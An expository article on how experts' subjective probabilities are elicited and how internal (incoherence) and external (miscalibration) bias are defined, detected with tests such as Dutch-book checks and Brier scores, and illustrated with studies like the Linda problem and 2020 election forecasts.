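# Internal and external bias in subjective probabilities, and the methods for correcting them

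## How experts are asked for probabilities

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes that something is or will be true. A probability of 0 means the person is certain it is false, 1 means they are certain it is true, and 0.5 means they think both are equally likely. Governments, companies and hospitals ask experts for such numbers when they have to make decisions before they know the relevant facts. An expert's probabilities have internal bias if they systematically conflict with one another or with the expert's other beliefs, and external bias if they are systematically wrong about what happens. Recognising either bias requires knowing how analysts obtain the numbers and which rules the numbers must satisfy.

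O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces the idea that a probability can be a degree of belief to Frank Ramsey in 1926, with later contributions from Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, a probability describes a person's state of mind. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, point out that there is therefore no "correct" probability in the world to compare it with. If someone gives a 0.6 probability of rain tomorrow, checking the rain gauge afterwards won't show whether 0.6 was the right figure. Two people who know different things can also give different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, even define information as anything that causes a person to change a probability.

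Many decisions depend on the probabilities of essentially unique events, such as an election, the outbreak of a war, the guilt of a defendant or the outcome of an operation. These probabilities have to come from personal judgment. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) compare the mind in this role to a measuring instrument, like a ruler or a balance, but admit that it is a much less satisfactory one. A surveyor can measure the same distance several times and average out the errors, but an expert who hears the same question twice will probably remember the first answer. The beliefs the analyst wants to measure also change as news comes in.

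The alternative is often a single best guess with no probability attached. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, a report from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, warns that important decisions may rest on estimates that the experts themselves are very unsure of, because the decision maker receives only single figures that don't show this doubt.

### Who takes part

Elicitation is the procedure an analyst uses to obtain probabilities from an expert. Older work often calls it "probability encoding", the term *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) used for extracting and quantifying a person's judgment about uncertain quantities. The three main parties are the expert, who knows the subject; the analyst, who designs the questions and works the answers into a usable form; and the decision maker, who has the authority to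 act and bears the consequences. The decision maker may use the expert's probability as it stands or change it in light of other knowledge.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, add a facilitator, who runs the conversation with the experts. One person can fill several of these roles. For example, a scientist quantifying their own uncertainty is both facilitator and expert. Hanea and her co-authors still prefer an analyst and a facilitator with no stake in the decision. They also insist that elicitation is for cases where data are missing or uninformative, and should not replace data that someone could collect.

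Early in 1975, Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, wanted an independent view of what would follow if the American-led talks with Egypt succeeded or failed. In *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, Lanir and Kahneman (2006) describe listing 22 events that might seriously worry a leader, among them all-out war with Syria and the loss of Iranian oil. Graduate students trained in probability then interviewed 19 intelligence analysts, academics and ministry officials for an average of three hours each. They asked each expert how likely each event was if the talks succeeded and how likely it was if they failed. The analysts with access to secret material gave answers that were, on the whole, no different from those of the other two groups, though 19 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

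The experts agreed that failure would make war more likely. The ministry's director-general read this and remarked, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." A decision analyst would consider it very large, because adding 0.1 to the probability of an all-out war is as bad, in expectation, as a tenth of the war. The minister found the report useful mainly for a few judgments that had surprised him. Kahneman came away with much less faith that leaders would use such numbers at all. Even a well-conducted elicitation can have little influence on decisions.

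### Two kinds of question

In *Judgement Under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman note that people usually express beliefs about uncertain events in phrases such as "chances are" and only occasionally as odds or probabilities. The analyst therefore has to ask for a number, and does so in one of two forms.

The simpler form asks for the probability of an event, such as rain tomorrow. The analyst should first make sure that the question has only one meaning. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend a "clairvoyance test", which Lanir and Kahneman also applied to their 22 events. A question is too vague if a clairvoyant who knows the whole future would have to ask what it means before answering. "Will it rain tomorrow?" fails the test unless it specifies the place, the hours, and how much water in the gauge counts as rain.

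An expert can state a probability directly or, if that is hard, choose between bets. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that uses a wheel of fortune with part of its face painted grey. The analyst offers two bets with the same prize, one that wins if the event occurs and one that wins if the wheel stops on grey. The analyst enlarges the grey part if the expert prefers to bet on the event, and shrinks it if the expert prefers the wheel, until the expert has no preference. The grey share of the wheel is then the expert's probability, so 60% grey means a probability of 0.6.

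The other form of question concerns a quantity, such as a cost, a temperature or a number of sales. The expert answers with fractiles, which are values that the expert thinks the quantity has a stated probability of not exceeding. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) give the example of a publisher forecasting the sales of a new textbook. The publisher thinks there is a 1% chance that the book will sell fewer than 3,000 copies and a 99% chance that it will sell fewer than 25,000, so 3,000 is the 0.01 fractile and 25,000 is the 0.99 fractile. If the publisher is right about his or her own knowledge, the range between them should contain the true figure with a probability of 98%. A second expert who gives 5,000 and 15,000 for the same two fractiles is claiming to know a good deal more about the book's sales.

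Analysts ask for other fractiles in the same way. The 0.5 fractile is the median, the value that the expert thinks the quantity is equally likely to be above or below. The expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the quantity lies between the 0.25 and 0.75 fractiles. Three fractiles are typically enough for the analyst to draw a curve through them and read off the probability that the quantity falls below any other value.

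The two forms differ partly in wording. Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that a question about the population of Brazil can always be turned into a question about an event, such as whether the population exceeds 85 million. Similarly, a 0.99 fractile of 25,000 copies expresses the same belief as a probability of 0.01 that the book will sell more than 25,000. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for fractiles for continuous quantities, because some practitioners think people find it easier to answer in copies or degrees than in probabilities. They know of no experiment designed to compare the alternatives directly, so the advice is based on experience and argument.

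### Three laws of probability

An expert may give a single event any probability from 0 to 1, but several probabilities from the same expert must be consistent with one another. An event that is certain must have a probability of 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does must be the sum of their separate probabilities.

The probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, because exactly one of the two must happen. An expert who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 must therefore give no rain a probability of 0.4.

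The same addition works for any number of events that exclude one another. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* describes how one of its three authors estimated what another would die of. The assessor gave 0.33 to heart failure and 0.27 to cancer, which implies 0.60 for one or the other, then 0.23 to all other diseases and 0.12 to unnatural causes. These four cover every way of dying, so they should total 1, but they total 0.95. Lindley and colleagues remark that such failures are quite common when there are more than two or three events to keep track of.

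The third rule concerns conditional probabilities, that is, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is the case. Take a meteorologist who gives 0.4 to rain on Monday, and 0.8 to rain on Tuesday if Monday is wet. The probability of rain on both days must then be 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. By the same reasoning, the overall probability of any event is the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each condition. Lindley and colleagues illustrate this with an energy crisis, which may come about with or without an oil embargo:

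P(crisis) = P(crisis if embargo) × P(embargo) + P(crisis if no embargo) × P(no embargo)

Suppose an expert puts the chance of an embargo at 0.2, and the chance of a crisis at 0.7 with an embargo and 0.1 without one. The overall chance of a crisis is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22. This is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.1, so it must lie between them. If the expert had put the overall chance at 0.8, the answers would be inconsistent whatever the chance of an embargo.

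The expert could also estimate the same probability by starting from the chance of a breakthrough in solar power, or by judging the chance of the crisis directly, without conditions. All these methods should give the same number, but they generally do not.

### Coherence, calibration and the Brier score

A set of probabilities is coherent if it agrees with the laws of probability. The probabilities given above for causes of death are incoherent. The analyst can tell this from the answers alone, without knowing the outcomes.

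A person is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which they give a probability of 70% should happen. A long record of forecasts can show whether a person is calibrated, but a single forecast cannot, because an event with a probability of 0.7 will sometimes not happen. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that if someone gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the assessments. Calibration also applies to ranges, so about 98% of an expert's 98% ranges should contain the true value. A poorly calibrated forecaster can still be useful. If it rains on only half of the days to which a meteorologist gives a two-thirds chance of rain, a listener who knows this can treat the forecast as a one-half chance.

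The Brier score measures how far probabilities lie from what happened. It is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines a forecaster's score as the average of these squares over a set of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 for rain scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry, while someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. An older version adds up the squares for all the possible outcomes, which doubles the score when there are two, such as rain and no rain, so scores from different studies are not always directly comparable.

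A bias is a systematic error, like that of a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning. A scale that reads a little high one morning and a little low the next has noise, which in judgments means random variation. Averaging many readings removes most of the noise but none of the bias, so a correction that works on one kind of error may do nothing for the other. Kahneman and Tversky hold that errors of judgment are often systematic.

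Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 for rain tomorrow and, when the analyst asks separately, 0.3 for no rain. The analyst can tell today that the two answers are incoherent, because they sum to 0.9, but not which one to trust. The second answer implies a 0.7 chance of rain, which would earn a better Brier score than 0.6 if it rains (0.09 against 0.16) and a worse one if it does not (0.49 against 0.36). The missing 0.1 might also be noise. If the analyst asked on many different days and the pairs summed to 1.1 about as often as to 0.9, noise would be the natural explanation. If the sums kept falling short of 1, the forecaster would have an internal bias, and the analyst would still have to compare the forecasts with whether it rained to find out about any external bias.

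## What makes a stated probability biased

The missing 0.1 could also come from a reporting error, in which the forecaster states a number that differs from their belief. The forecaster may firmly believe that the chance of rain is 0.7, which is coherent with the 0.3 for no rain, but say 0.6 because listeners complain when it stays dry after a forecast of rain. An analyst can easily mistake this for internal or external bias, because the analyst hears only the stated number.

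### Three faults

A conflict among a person's probabilities, or between them and the person's other beliefs, counts as internal bias only if it recurs in the same form, so a single addition error does not qualify. An analyst looks for such conflicts by comparing the person's answers with one another and asking what else the person believes.

External bias is a systematic error about what happens. It shows up over a long series, as when events given a probability of 0.9 happen only 70% of the time. Someone whose probabilities are too extreme is also biased, because they predictably give likely events too much probability and unlikely events too little. Ignorance alone is not an external bias. In a place where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who says 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated, despite telling listeners nothing about tomorrow in particular.

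Reporting error is the gap between the probability a person believes and the one the person states. It can be random, as when someone turns the same vague feeling into 0.6 one day and 0.7 the next, or it can be deliberate. Staël von Holstein and Matheson describe a sales manager who gives a low forecast so that actual sales will look good by comparison, and a project manager who overstates what a new project will achieve to protect its funding. Both managers may have coherent and accurate beliefs.

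An awkward question, such as asking for odds from someone who never bets, can also cause reporting error. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) cites an experiment in which 36 students forecast events such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar in the next two months. 29 of them were better calibrated when they answered in probabilities than in odds. Their knowledge was presumably the same in both cases, so part of the error probably came from the scale, although thinking in odds may also have changed how they judged the events.

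### Coherence and correspondence

Researchers more often discuss internal bias in terms of coherence, and external bias in terms of calibration or correspondence. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction*, credits the psychologist Kenneth Hammond with introducing coherence and correspondence as two standards for judging whether people are rational. The words come from philosophy. In a coherence theory of truth, a belief is true if it fits with other beliefs, and in a correspondence theory, it is true if it fits the facts.

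Hammond argued that the choice of standard affects the verdict on human judgment. Researchers who test people against logic and the laws of probability (coherence) tend to conclude that people judge badly, while those who check how well judgments match events (correspondence) are often more favourable. The two groups can seem to disagree when they have measured different things. The division is not clean, however. Hammond associated Tversky and Kahneman's research with coherence, but in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973) they also reported that people's ranges for unknown quantities are too narrow, which is a failure of correspondence.

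Correspondence is a broader idea than calibration. A doctor who ranks patients correctly by risk but states twice the true risk for each is badly calibrated, yet the ranking corresponds well to the facts.

Wright and colleagues compare coherence and calibration to reliability and validity, the two qualities of a good measurement. A metre rule that is 99 cm long gives the same wrong length every time, so it is reliable but not valid. An elastic rule is neither, because its length changes. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because reliability usually means getting the same result again. A forecaster who says 0.6 for rain and 0.3 for no rain every morning is reliable in that sense but incoherent, because the two probabilities don't add up to 1.

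### The world, the belief and the number

Lindley and colleagues built a model that shows where each fault arises. It has three parts:

- A is the set of events in the world, such as whether it rains on Monday and on Tuesday.
- π (the Greek letter pi) is the set of coherent probabilities that the person would have for those events.
- q is the set of numbers the person states.

The analyst hears q at once and learns A later, but never observes π. Suppose the meteorologist who gave 0.4 to rain on Monday, and 0.8 to rain on Tuesday if Monday is wet, gives 0.2 to rain on both days instead of the required 0.32. These three numbers are values of q, and they cannot all equal π, because π obeys the laws of probability by definition.

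External bias is a systematic mismatch between a person's considered beliefs, π, and events, A. Reporting error is the difference between π and the probabilities the person states, q. Incoherence is a conflict among the stated probabilities.

Lindley and colleagues attribute all of the difference between π and q to the person's difficulty in articulating probabilities. Their account leaves out someone who sincerely holds incoherent beliefs and states them exactly, and who therefore has an internal bias but no reporting error. To cover this case, π has to mean what the person would believe after enough reflection. The difference between π and q can then come from both incoherent thinking and misstatement, and an analyst who knows only q cannot tell how much comes from each.

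The model also includes an investigator, who may be an outsider or the expert thinking more carefully. The investigator needs three opinions: how likely the events are, how the expert's beliefs usually differ between cases where the event will happen and cases where it will not, and how far the expert's stated numbers stray from those beliefs. Lindley and colleagues compare this to assessing a diagnostic instrument. For example, an investigator would judge what probability of appendicitis a doctor will give for a patient who has it, and for a patient whose pain has another cause.

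They assume that once the belief π is known, the stated probability q provides no further information about A. In the rain example, this means that among days when the forecaster holds the same belief, misstatements are no more common before wet days than before dry ones.

Their numerical example uses log-odds, a scale on which probabilities near 0 and 1 are spread out:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

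A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.73 has log-odds of about 1, and 0.88 has log-odds of about 2. Suppose the investigator thinks rain is as likely as not. In log-odds, the expert's beliefs average +1 before wet days and −1 before dry ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The expert's belief will usually be between 0.27 and 0.95 before a wet day and between 0.05 and 0.73 before a dry one. Suppose also that the stated numbers differ randomly from the beliefs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. An expert who believes 0.5 may then state anything from 0.27 to 0.73.

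This expert can tell wet days from dry ones fairly well, and the reporting errors average zero on the log-odds scale. But the beliefs still have an external bias because they are too cautious. By Lindley and colleagues' formula, the true log-odds of rain are twice the log-odds the expert believes. On days when the expert believes the probability of rain is 0.73, it will rain about 88% of the time.

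The beliefs would be perfectly calibrated if their standard deviation were about 1.41 instead of 1. But even then, reporting error could make the expert look biased. If the stated numbers differ from these beliefs by random error with a standard deviation of 1, it will rain on only about 79% of the days for which the expert states 0.88. The expert looks overconfident because many of the high numbers come from more moderate beliefs that random error has pushed upwards. This may be common, since Wright and colleagues refer to a sizeable literature in which random error accounts for much, though not all, of the observed poor calibration.

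### Whether a coherent belief exists

The model depends on π, which nobody can observe and which may not exist. Lindley and colleagues say only that a person has coherent probabilities "in some sense". They place themselves between a rationalist position, which assumes people are coherent, and an empiricist one, which denies that they are.

The meteorologist's answers show why someone might doubt that there is a single π to find. They become coherent if the probability of rain on both days rises from 0.2 to 0.32, if the probability of rain on Tuesday after a wet Monday falls from 0.8 to 0.5, or if the probability of rain on Monday falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The answers don't show which of these the meteorologist really believes. Lindley and colleagues quote Leonard Savage's complaint that, under the theory of subjective probability, people must remove an inconsistency but have no rule for choosing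 which opinion to give up. People tend to keep the opinions they feel surer of, but Savage knew of no precise way to define "sure".

Tversky and Kahneman give a psychological reason for doubt. Formal theory defines a person's probabilities by the bets the person would accept, but they argue that people usually judge how likely something is first and choose their bets accordingly. People often make that judgment with a mental shortcut, such as deciding whether someone is a librarian by how closely they resemble a typical one. There is no reason to expect probabilities from such shortcuts to obey the laws of probability or reflect a coherent set of beliefs. Tversky co-wrote both papers, though, so he evidently still thought the model was useful.

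Lindley and colleagues discuss the related objection that if people are fallible, there is no reason to assume the investigator is coherent, and that a person with access to a coherent investigator should not give inconsistent answers to begin with. They reply that someone's judgments have to be coherent, or the judgments used to correct the expert would need correcting themselves, and so on without end. They also think it reasonable to suppose that a fallible person can find and repair inconsistencies when in a more reflective mood, perhaps with paper and pencil.

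This makes π an idealisation, the beliefs a person would reach with time and help. That is enough to distinguish the faults, but the same person might reach different coherent sets of beliefs after reflecting on two occasions. Lindley and colleagues also concede that no one had yet shown whether people could supply the three opinions the model needs for any nontrivial problem.

### The pragmatic, semantic and syntactic tests

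Lindley and colleagues distinguish three ways of testing probabilities. One, the pragmatic test, compares a probability with a value calculated or estimated from data. For example, the chance of being dealt a royal flush in five cards is 1 in 649,740, so a player who puts it at 1 in 1,000 is wrong. Traffic records can similarly be used to check a stated chance of a road accident. The unique events that matter most to decision makers usually have no reliable figure for comparison.

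A semantic test checks whether a person uses the probability scale with its proper meaning, which is a matter of calibration. Lindley and colleagues conclude that a meteorologist is misusing the scale if it rains only half the time after a forecast of two-thirds. But the same record could come from a meteorologist who thinks the chance is a half and says two-thirds, which is a reporting error, or from one who believes the chance is two-thirds, which is an external bias. Correcting the reporting error requires learning how to use the numbers, while correcting the external bias requires learning more about the weather.

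A syntactic test checks whether the numbers obey the laws of probability. Some violations are harder to notice than probabilities that don't add up to 1. The person who estimated how a colleague would die gave heart failure a probability of 0.33 and cancer 0.27, a ratio of 1.22. Assuming the death would be natural, the same person gave 0.41 and 0.31, a ratio of 1.32. Both causes are natural, so ruling out unnatural deaths should raise both probabilities in the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged.

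Pragmatic and semantic tests can reveal external bias, and syntactic tests can reveal incoherence. None of them isolates reporting error, because all three start from the stated probability. Syntactic tests also miss conflicts with beliefs the analyst has not asked about.

### Rival definitions of bias

Definitions of bias differ in the standard they compare an answer with. Staël von Holstein and Matheson's manual, which grew out of an earlier version by Staël von Holstein and Carl Spetzler, defines a bias as a conscious or unconscious discrepancy between an expert's responses and an accurate description of what the expert knows. It calls the bias a displacement bias if the expert's whole range for a quantity is too high or too low, and a central bias if the range is narrower than the expert's knowledge justifies.

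Under this definition, an expert who accurately reports a mistaken belief is ill-informed but not biased. The definition therefore covers reporting error and leaves out much external bias. Its weakness is that nobody can inspect the expert's underlying knowledge. Staël von Holstein and Matheson admit that it is difficult to say whether any particular range is too narrow. They rely instead on experience comparing people's ranges with the true values, which fall near or beyond the ends far too often.

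Their use of the word "calibration" has the same difficulty. They call probabilities perfectly calibrated if the numbers fully match the person's own judgment, but they measure calibration by counting how often events happen. In their illustration, events to which a person gives a probability of 0.20 happen 35% of the time. They acknowledge that such a record cannot show whether motivation or faulty thinking caused the mismatch. It also cannot show whether the person believed 0.20 in the first place.

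Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, define a cognitive bias as a systematic discrepancy between the answer that a formal rule gives and the person's actual answer. This definition works well for incoherent probabilities but less well for overconfidence, which they also list as a bias. A range can be too narrow without breaking any law of probability, and this can be detected only by comparing the range with outcomes.

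Montibeller and von Winterfeldt treat motivational biases as a separate class, in which the desirability of an outcome influences the judgment. This class is defined by its cause, so it includes more than one of the three faults. A contractor who deliberately understates the cost of a project to win a bid is making a reporting error. But Montibeller and von Winterfeldt observe that people are often too optimistic about how long software will take even when nobody is pressing them and they have nothing to gain. If these people believe their estimates, the bias is external.

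Meyer, Booker and Bradshaw define bias most broadly, as a departure from a reference point that the analyst chooses. The reference point can be the expert's belief, a law of probability or the outcome, so the definition covers all three faults. But "biased" has no clear meaning until the analyst names the reference point. If a sales manager expects to sell 1,000 machines, forecasts 800 and then sells 800, the forecast departs from the manager's belief but matches the outcome.

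Tversky and Kahneman argue that, to be adequate, a person's probabilities must be consistent with each other and also compatible with the "entire web of beliefs" that the person holds. This web includes the person's knowledge of the subject, the laws of probability, and their own shortcuts and biases. Tversky and Kahneman therefore reject the conclusion of many writers that consistency is the only standard for evaluating probabilities because they are subjective. Under that standard, any coherent set would be as good as any other.

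Their argument is why the definition of internal bias includes conflict with other beliefs. Including it makes internal bias harder to detect, because an analyst can check a sum in seconds but cannot list everything an expert believes. Tversky and Kahneman accept that no simple formal procedure can check whether a probability is compatible with a person's other beliefs.

### Hard cases

Suppose a man gives winning the lottery next week a probability of 0.9 and not winning 0.1. He thinks each week's draw is independent of the others, so he gives 0.81 to winning in both of the next two weeks. His probabilities are coherent but have an obvious external bias, since only one ticket in ten million wins. Whether he also has an internal bias depends on what else he believes. If he agrees that the draw is fair and that ten million tickets have an equal chance, his probabilities conflict with his own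 beliefs. If he thinks the organisers have secretly fixed the draw in his favour, his beliefs may be entirely consistent, and questioning him would then reveal no conflict.

A doctor can have the opposite problem. Suppose that 61% of patients with a certain kind of abdominal pain have appendicitis. The doctor regularly gives such patients a probability of 0.62 for appendicitis and 0.40 for any other cause. These sum to 1.02, so the doctor has an internal bias. A colleague gives 0.30 and 0.70, which are coherent. For appendicitis, the doctor's average Brier score is about 0.238 and the colleague's about 0.334, so the incoherent doctor is much more accurate.

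Wright and colleagues argue that an incoherent judge cannot be well calibrated across the board. The doctor gives probabilities of 0.62 for appendicitis and 0.40 for other causes, but the real frequencies must sum to 1, so the errors in the two probabilities must total at least 0.02. The doctor therefore cannot be perfectly calibrated, but can still come very close because the incoherence is small.

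Tversky and Kahneman's example is a gambler who thinks that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. Suppose the gambler gives tails a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, 0.6 after one head and 0.7 after two. The probability of three heads in a row is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.06. The gambler can calculate the probability of every other three-toss sequence in the same way, and the probabilities will sum to 1. But the gambler also believes, like almost everyone, that a coin has no memory. If so, earlier tosses cannot affect the next one, and the probability of three heads is 0.125.

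The gambler has an internal bias even though the stated probabilities are coherent. In the model's terms, the analyst asked too few questions. If the analyst also asks whether earlier tosses affect later ones, and the gambler says no, the answers contradict one another. In this case, fitting one's other beliefs means being coherent over a larger set of questions. The gambler also has an external bias, since a fair coin produces three heads in a row about one time in eight, but the analyst can find the internal bias without tossing a coin.

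Lastly, people may know that an outcome is hard to predict but make extreme forecasts anyway. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, students read accounts of a trainee teacher's performance in one practice lesson. Some students rated the lesson on a percentile scale, on which 90 means better than 90% of a comparison group. Others predicted, on the same kind of scale, how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were just as extreme as the ratings. If a single lesson provided no information about later success, the sensible prediction for every teacher would be about the middle of the scale.

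Tversky and Kahneman say that the students undoubtedly knew that one lesson is a poor guide to a career. If so, their forecasts conflicted with their own beliefs, which is an internal bias. But this is an assumption, and if the students had thought that a single lesson was an excellent guide, their forecasts would have been consistent with their beliefs, though mistaken. Psychologists who interview job candidates are a clearer example of internal bias. Tversky and Kahneman note that these interviewers often feel very confident in their predictions even when they know the extensive research showing that selection interviews predict poorly.

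### Other uses of "internal" and "external"

Lindley and colleagues use the words "internal" and "external" for two approaches to reconciliation, the task of replacing conflicting probabilities with a coherent set. The internal approach uses the stated numbers to estimate the person's own coherent beliefs. In the external approach, an investigator treats the numbers as evidence and revises his or her own probabilities for the events. The words indicate whose probabilities the procedure produces, not the kind of bias it corrects. An investigator who knows that an expert is overconfident can allow for this in the external approach.

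Some writers also call a prediction internal if it starts from the details of the case, and external if it starts from the record of similar cases. Staël von Holstein and Matheson call these two kinds of evidence "specific" and "general" information. For the maintenance cost of a new aircraft, the specific information is its design and materials, and the general information is what similar aircraft have cost to maintain. A forecast based only on the design is internal in this sense, but its typical fault is external bias, because the costs may turn out much higher than forecast.

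Finally, people can attribute uncertainty to themselves or to the world, which psychologists call internal and external uncertainty. Someone who has forgotten whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon is uncertain because of what they don't know, while someone waiting for a coin to land usually attributes the uncertainty to chance. A person might give a probability of 0.5 in both situations, and the source of the uncertainty wouldn't by itself make either answer biased.

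## Internal bias: how inconsistency is found and measured

An analyst can test a set of answers for incoherence by checking whether betting against the expert could guarantee a profit. The idea comes from de Finetti, and Nau (1981) proves a general version of it in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*. The analyst treats each stated probability as the price, in pounds, of a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, and supposes that the expert must buy or sell any ticket at its price. Some combination of tickets is certain to lose the expert money if and only if the probabilities break the laws of probability.

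If a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.3 to no rain, a bettor can buy a £1 ticket on each from the forecaster for 90p in total, and one of them must pay out. In one of Nau's examples, an expert gives 0.6 to each of two events that cannot both happen. The bettor sells the expert a £1 ticket on each, collects £1.20 and pays out at most £1.

For a conditional probability, the two sides cancel the bet and refund the price if the condition fails. The meteorologist who gave 0.4 to rain on Monday, 0.8 to rain on Tuesday if Monday is wet, and only 0.2 to rain on both days will lose 12p to a bettor who makes these three trades:

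| Bettor's trade | Monday dry | Monday wet, Tuesday dry | Both days wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys one ticket on rain both days at £0.20 | −£0.20 | −£0.20 | +£0.80 |
| Sells one ticket on Tuesday rain at £0.80, cancelled if Monday is dry | £0 | +£0.80 | −£0.20 |
| Sells 0.8 of a ticket on Monday rain at £0.40 | +£0.32 | −£0.48 | −£0.48 |
| Total | +£0.12 | +£0.12 | +£0.12 |

Nau shows that the search for such trades is a linear programming problem, a standard calculation that computers solve quickly. It finds either a coherent set of probabilities that fits all the expert's prices or a set of bets that is certain to win. An analyst can therefore check dozens of answers together and find conflicts that nobody would notice by eye.

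### The size of an inconsistency

The bettor's certain profit can also measure how incoherent the answers are, as long as the bettor may trade at most one ticket per question. Without a limit, doubling the bets would double the profit. The measure is 0 for coherent answers, 0.05 for the person whose four probabilities for a colleague's cause of death totalled 0.95, 0.10 for the forecaster and 0.12 for the meteorologist. The meteorologist's figure is the gap between the 0.20 they stated for rain on both days and the 0.32 that their other answers imply.

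This measure is never negative, so random gaps add to it instead of cancelling out. An analyst can separate internal bias from noise by keeping the sign of each gap and averaging over many sets of answers.

### Conjunctions judged likelier than their parts

A conjunction is the event that two things both happen, and it can't be more probable than either of them. Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people follow this rule by describing a woman, Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Participants ranked several statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller, and that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. According to *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*, 85% ranked the conjunction as more probable than her being a bank teller. When participants rated each statement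 from 1 to 9 instead, 82% still made the error.

Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their ranking was reasonable. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews experiments that guarded against this, either by listing that reading as a separate option or by asking people to bet. The error rate fell to between 10% and 50%. It was between 20% and 40% when participants estimated how many people in a group fitted each description. The original wording therefore probably caused a good part of the 85% error rate, but some people still make the error when the question is clearer.

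Tversky and Kahneman explained the error by proposing that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. But people also make the error when they can't judge by resemblance. Costello and Watts cite an experiment with questions about imaginary aliens, and others in which people bet on future events.

In the largest recent test, reported in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) questioned people in the United States just before the 2020 presidential election. The 1,162 participants they analysed each gave 78 probabilities for Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning particular states. In 59.4% of cases, a participant gave a conjunction, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Michigan, a higher probability than at least one of its parts, and in 36.7% of cases,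 a higher probability than both. Participants who did better on a three-question test of careful thinking made fewer of these errors.

### Parts that sum to more than the whole

Costello and Watts report that when people judge the probabilities of an event's separate parts, those probabilities reliably sum to more than the probability they give the whole event, and the excess grows with the number of parts. An exception is an event and its opposite, whose probabilities sum to 1 on average in most studies.

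Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to account for both findings. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has some amount of support, s, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The probability of A as opposed to B is A's share of the total:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Suppose a mechanic is wondering why a car won't start. The mechanic thinks of 4 units of support for "an electrical fault" and 6 for "some other fault", and so gives an electrical fault a probability of 0.4. If the analyst instead asks about "a flat battery, a blown fuse or another electrical fault", the mechanic may think of evidence that the general phrase didn't bring to mind. Support for an electrical fault might rise to 6, and its probability to 0.5, although the event is the same. If the analyst asks about the battery,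 the fuse and the rest separately, the probabilities similarly add up to more than 0.4.

The formula makes the probabilities of A and B sum to 1 however much support each has. Costello and Watts object that support theory therefore assumes the exception for opposites instead of explaining it.

Huang and colleagues found that the exception does not always hold. In their election data, 72.1% of the pairs that should have summed to 1 came to more than 1. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because participants judged Biden's and Trump's chances in each state within a short time of each other, at the start of the session. The chance of another candidate winning can't explain the excess either, since it would make the sum slightly less than 1. However, the questions named the two candidates and never asked about a candidate "not winning", which may have made the conflict harder to see. Imannezhad,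 Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, note that nobody has established how far the result extends to other kinds of question.

### Answers that depend on the categories

An analyst who wants probabilities for next year's sales must divide the possible figures into ranges. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, show that the choice of ranges affects the probabilities people give, an effect they call partition dependence. People's probabilities are biased towards an equal split over whatever categories the analyst lists. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

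The number of categories can depend on phrasing alone. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, so the starting point is 1/2. "Which day will be the hottest?" suggests seven, so the starting point for Sunday is 1/7. A person who adjusts too little from each starting point will give Sunday a higher probability when asked the yes-or-no question, even though the event is the same.

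Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, put this into a formula that adds a term for the equal split to a term for the evidence. Prava and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, extend the approach to experts who answer a series of questions online or in a workbook, where earlier answers also affect later ones. Their model treats a stated probability as a weighted average:

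stated probability = w₁ × belief + w₂ × equal split + w₃ × previous answer + w₄ × answer implied by earlier ones + random error

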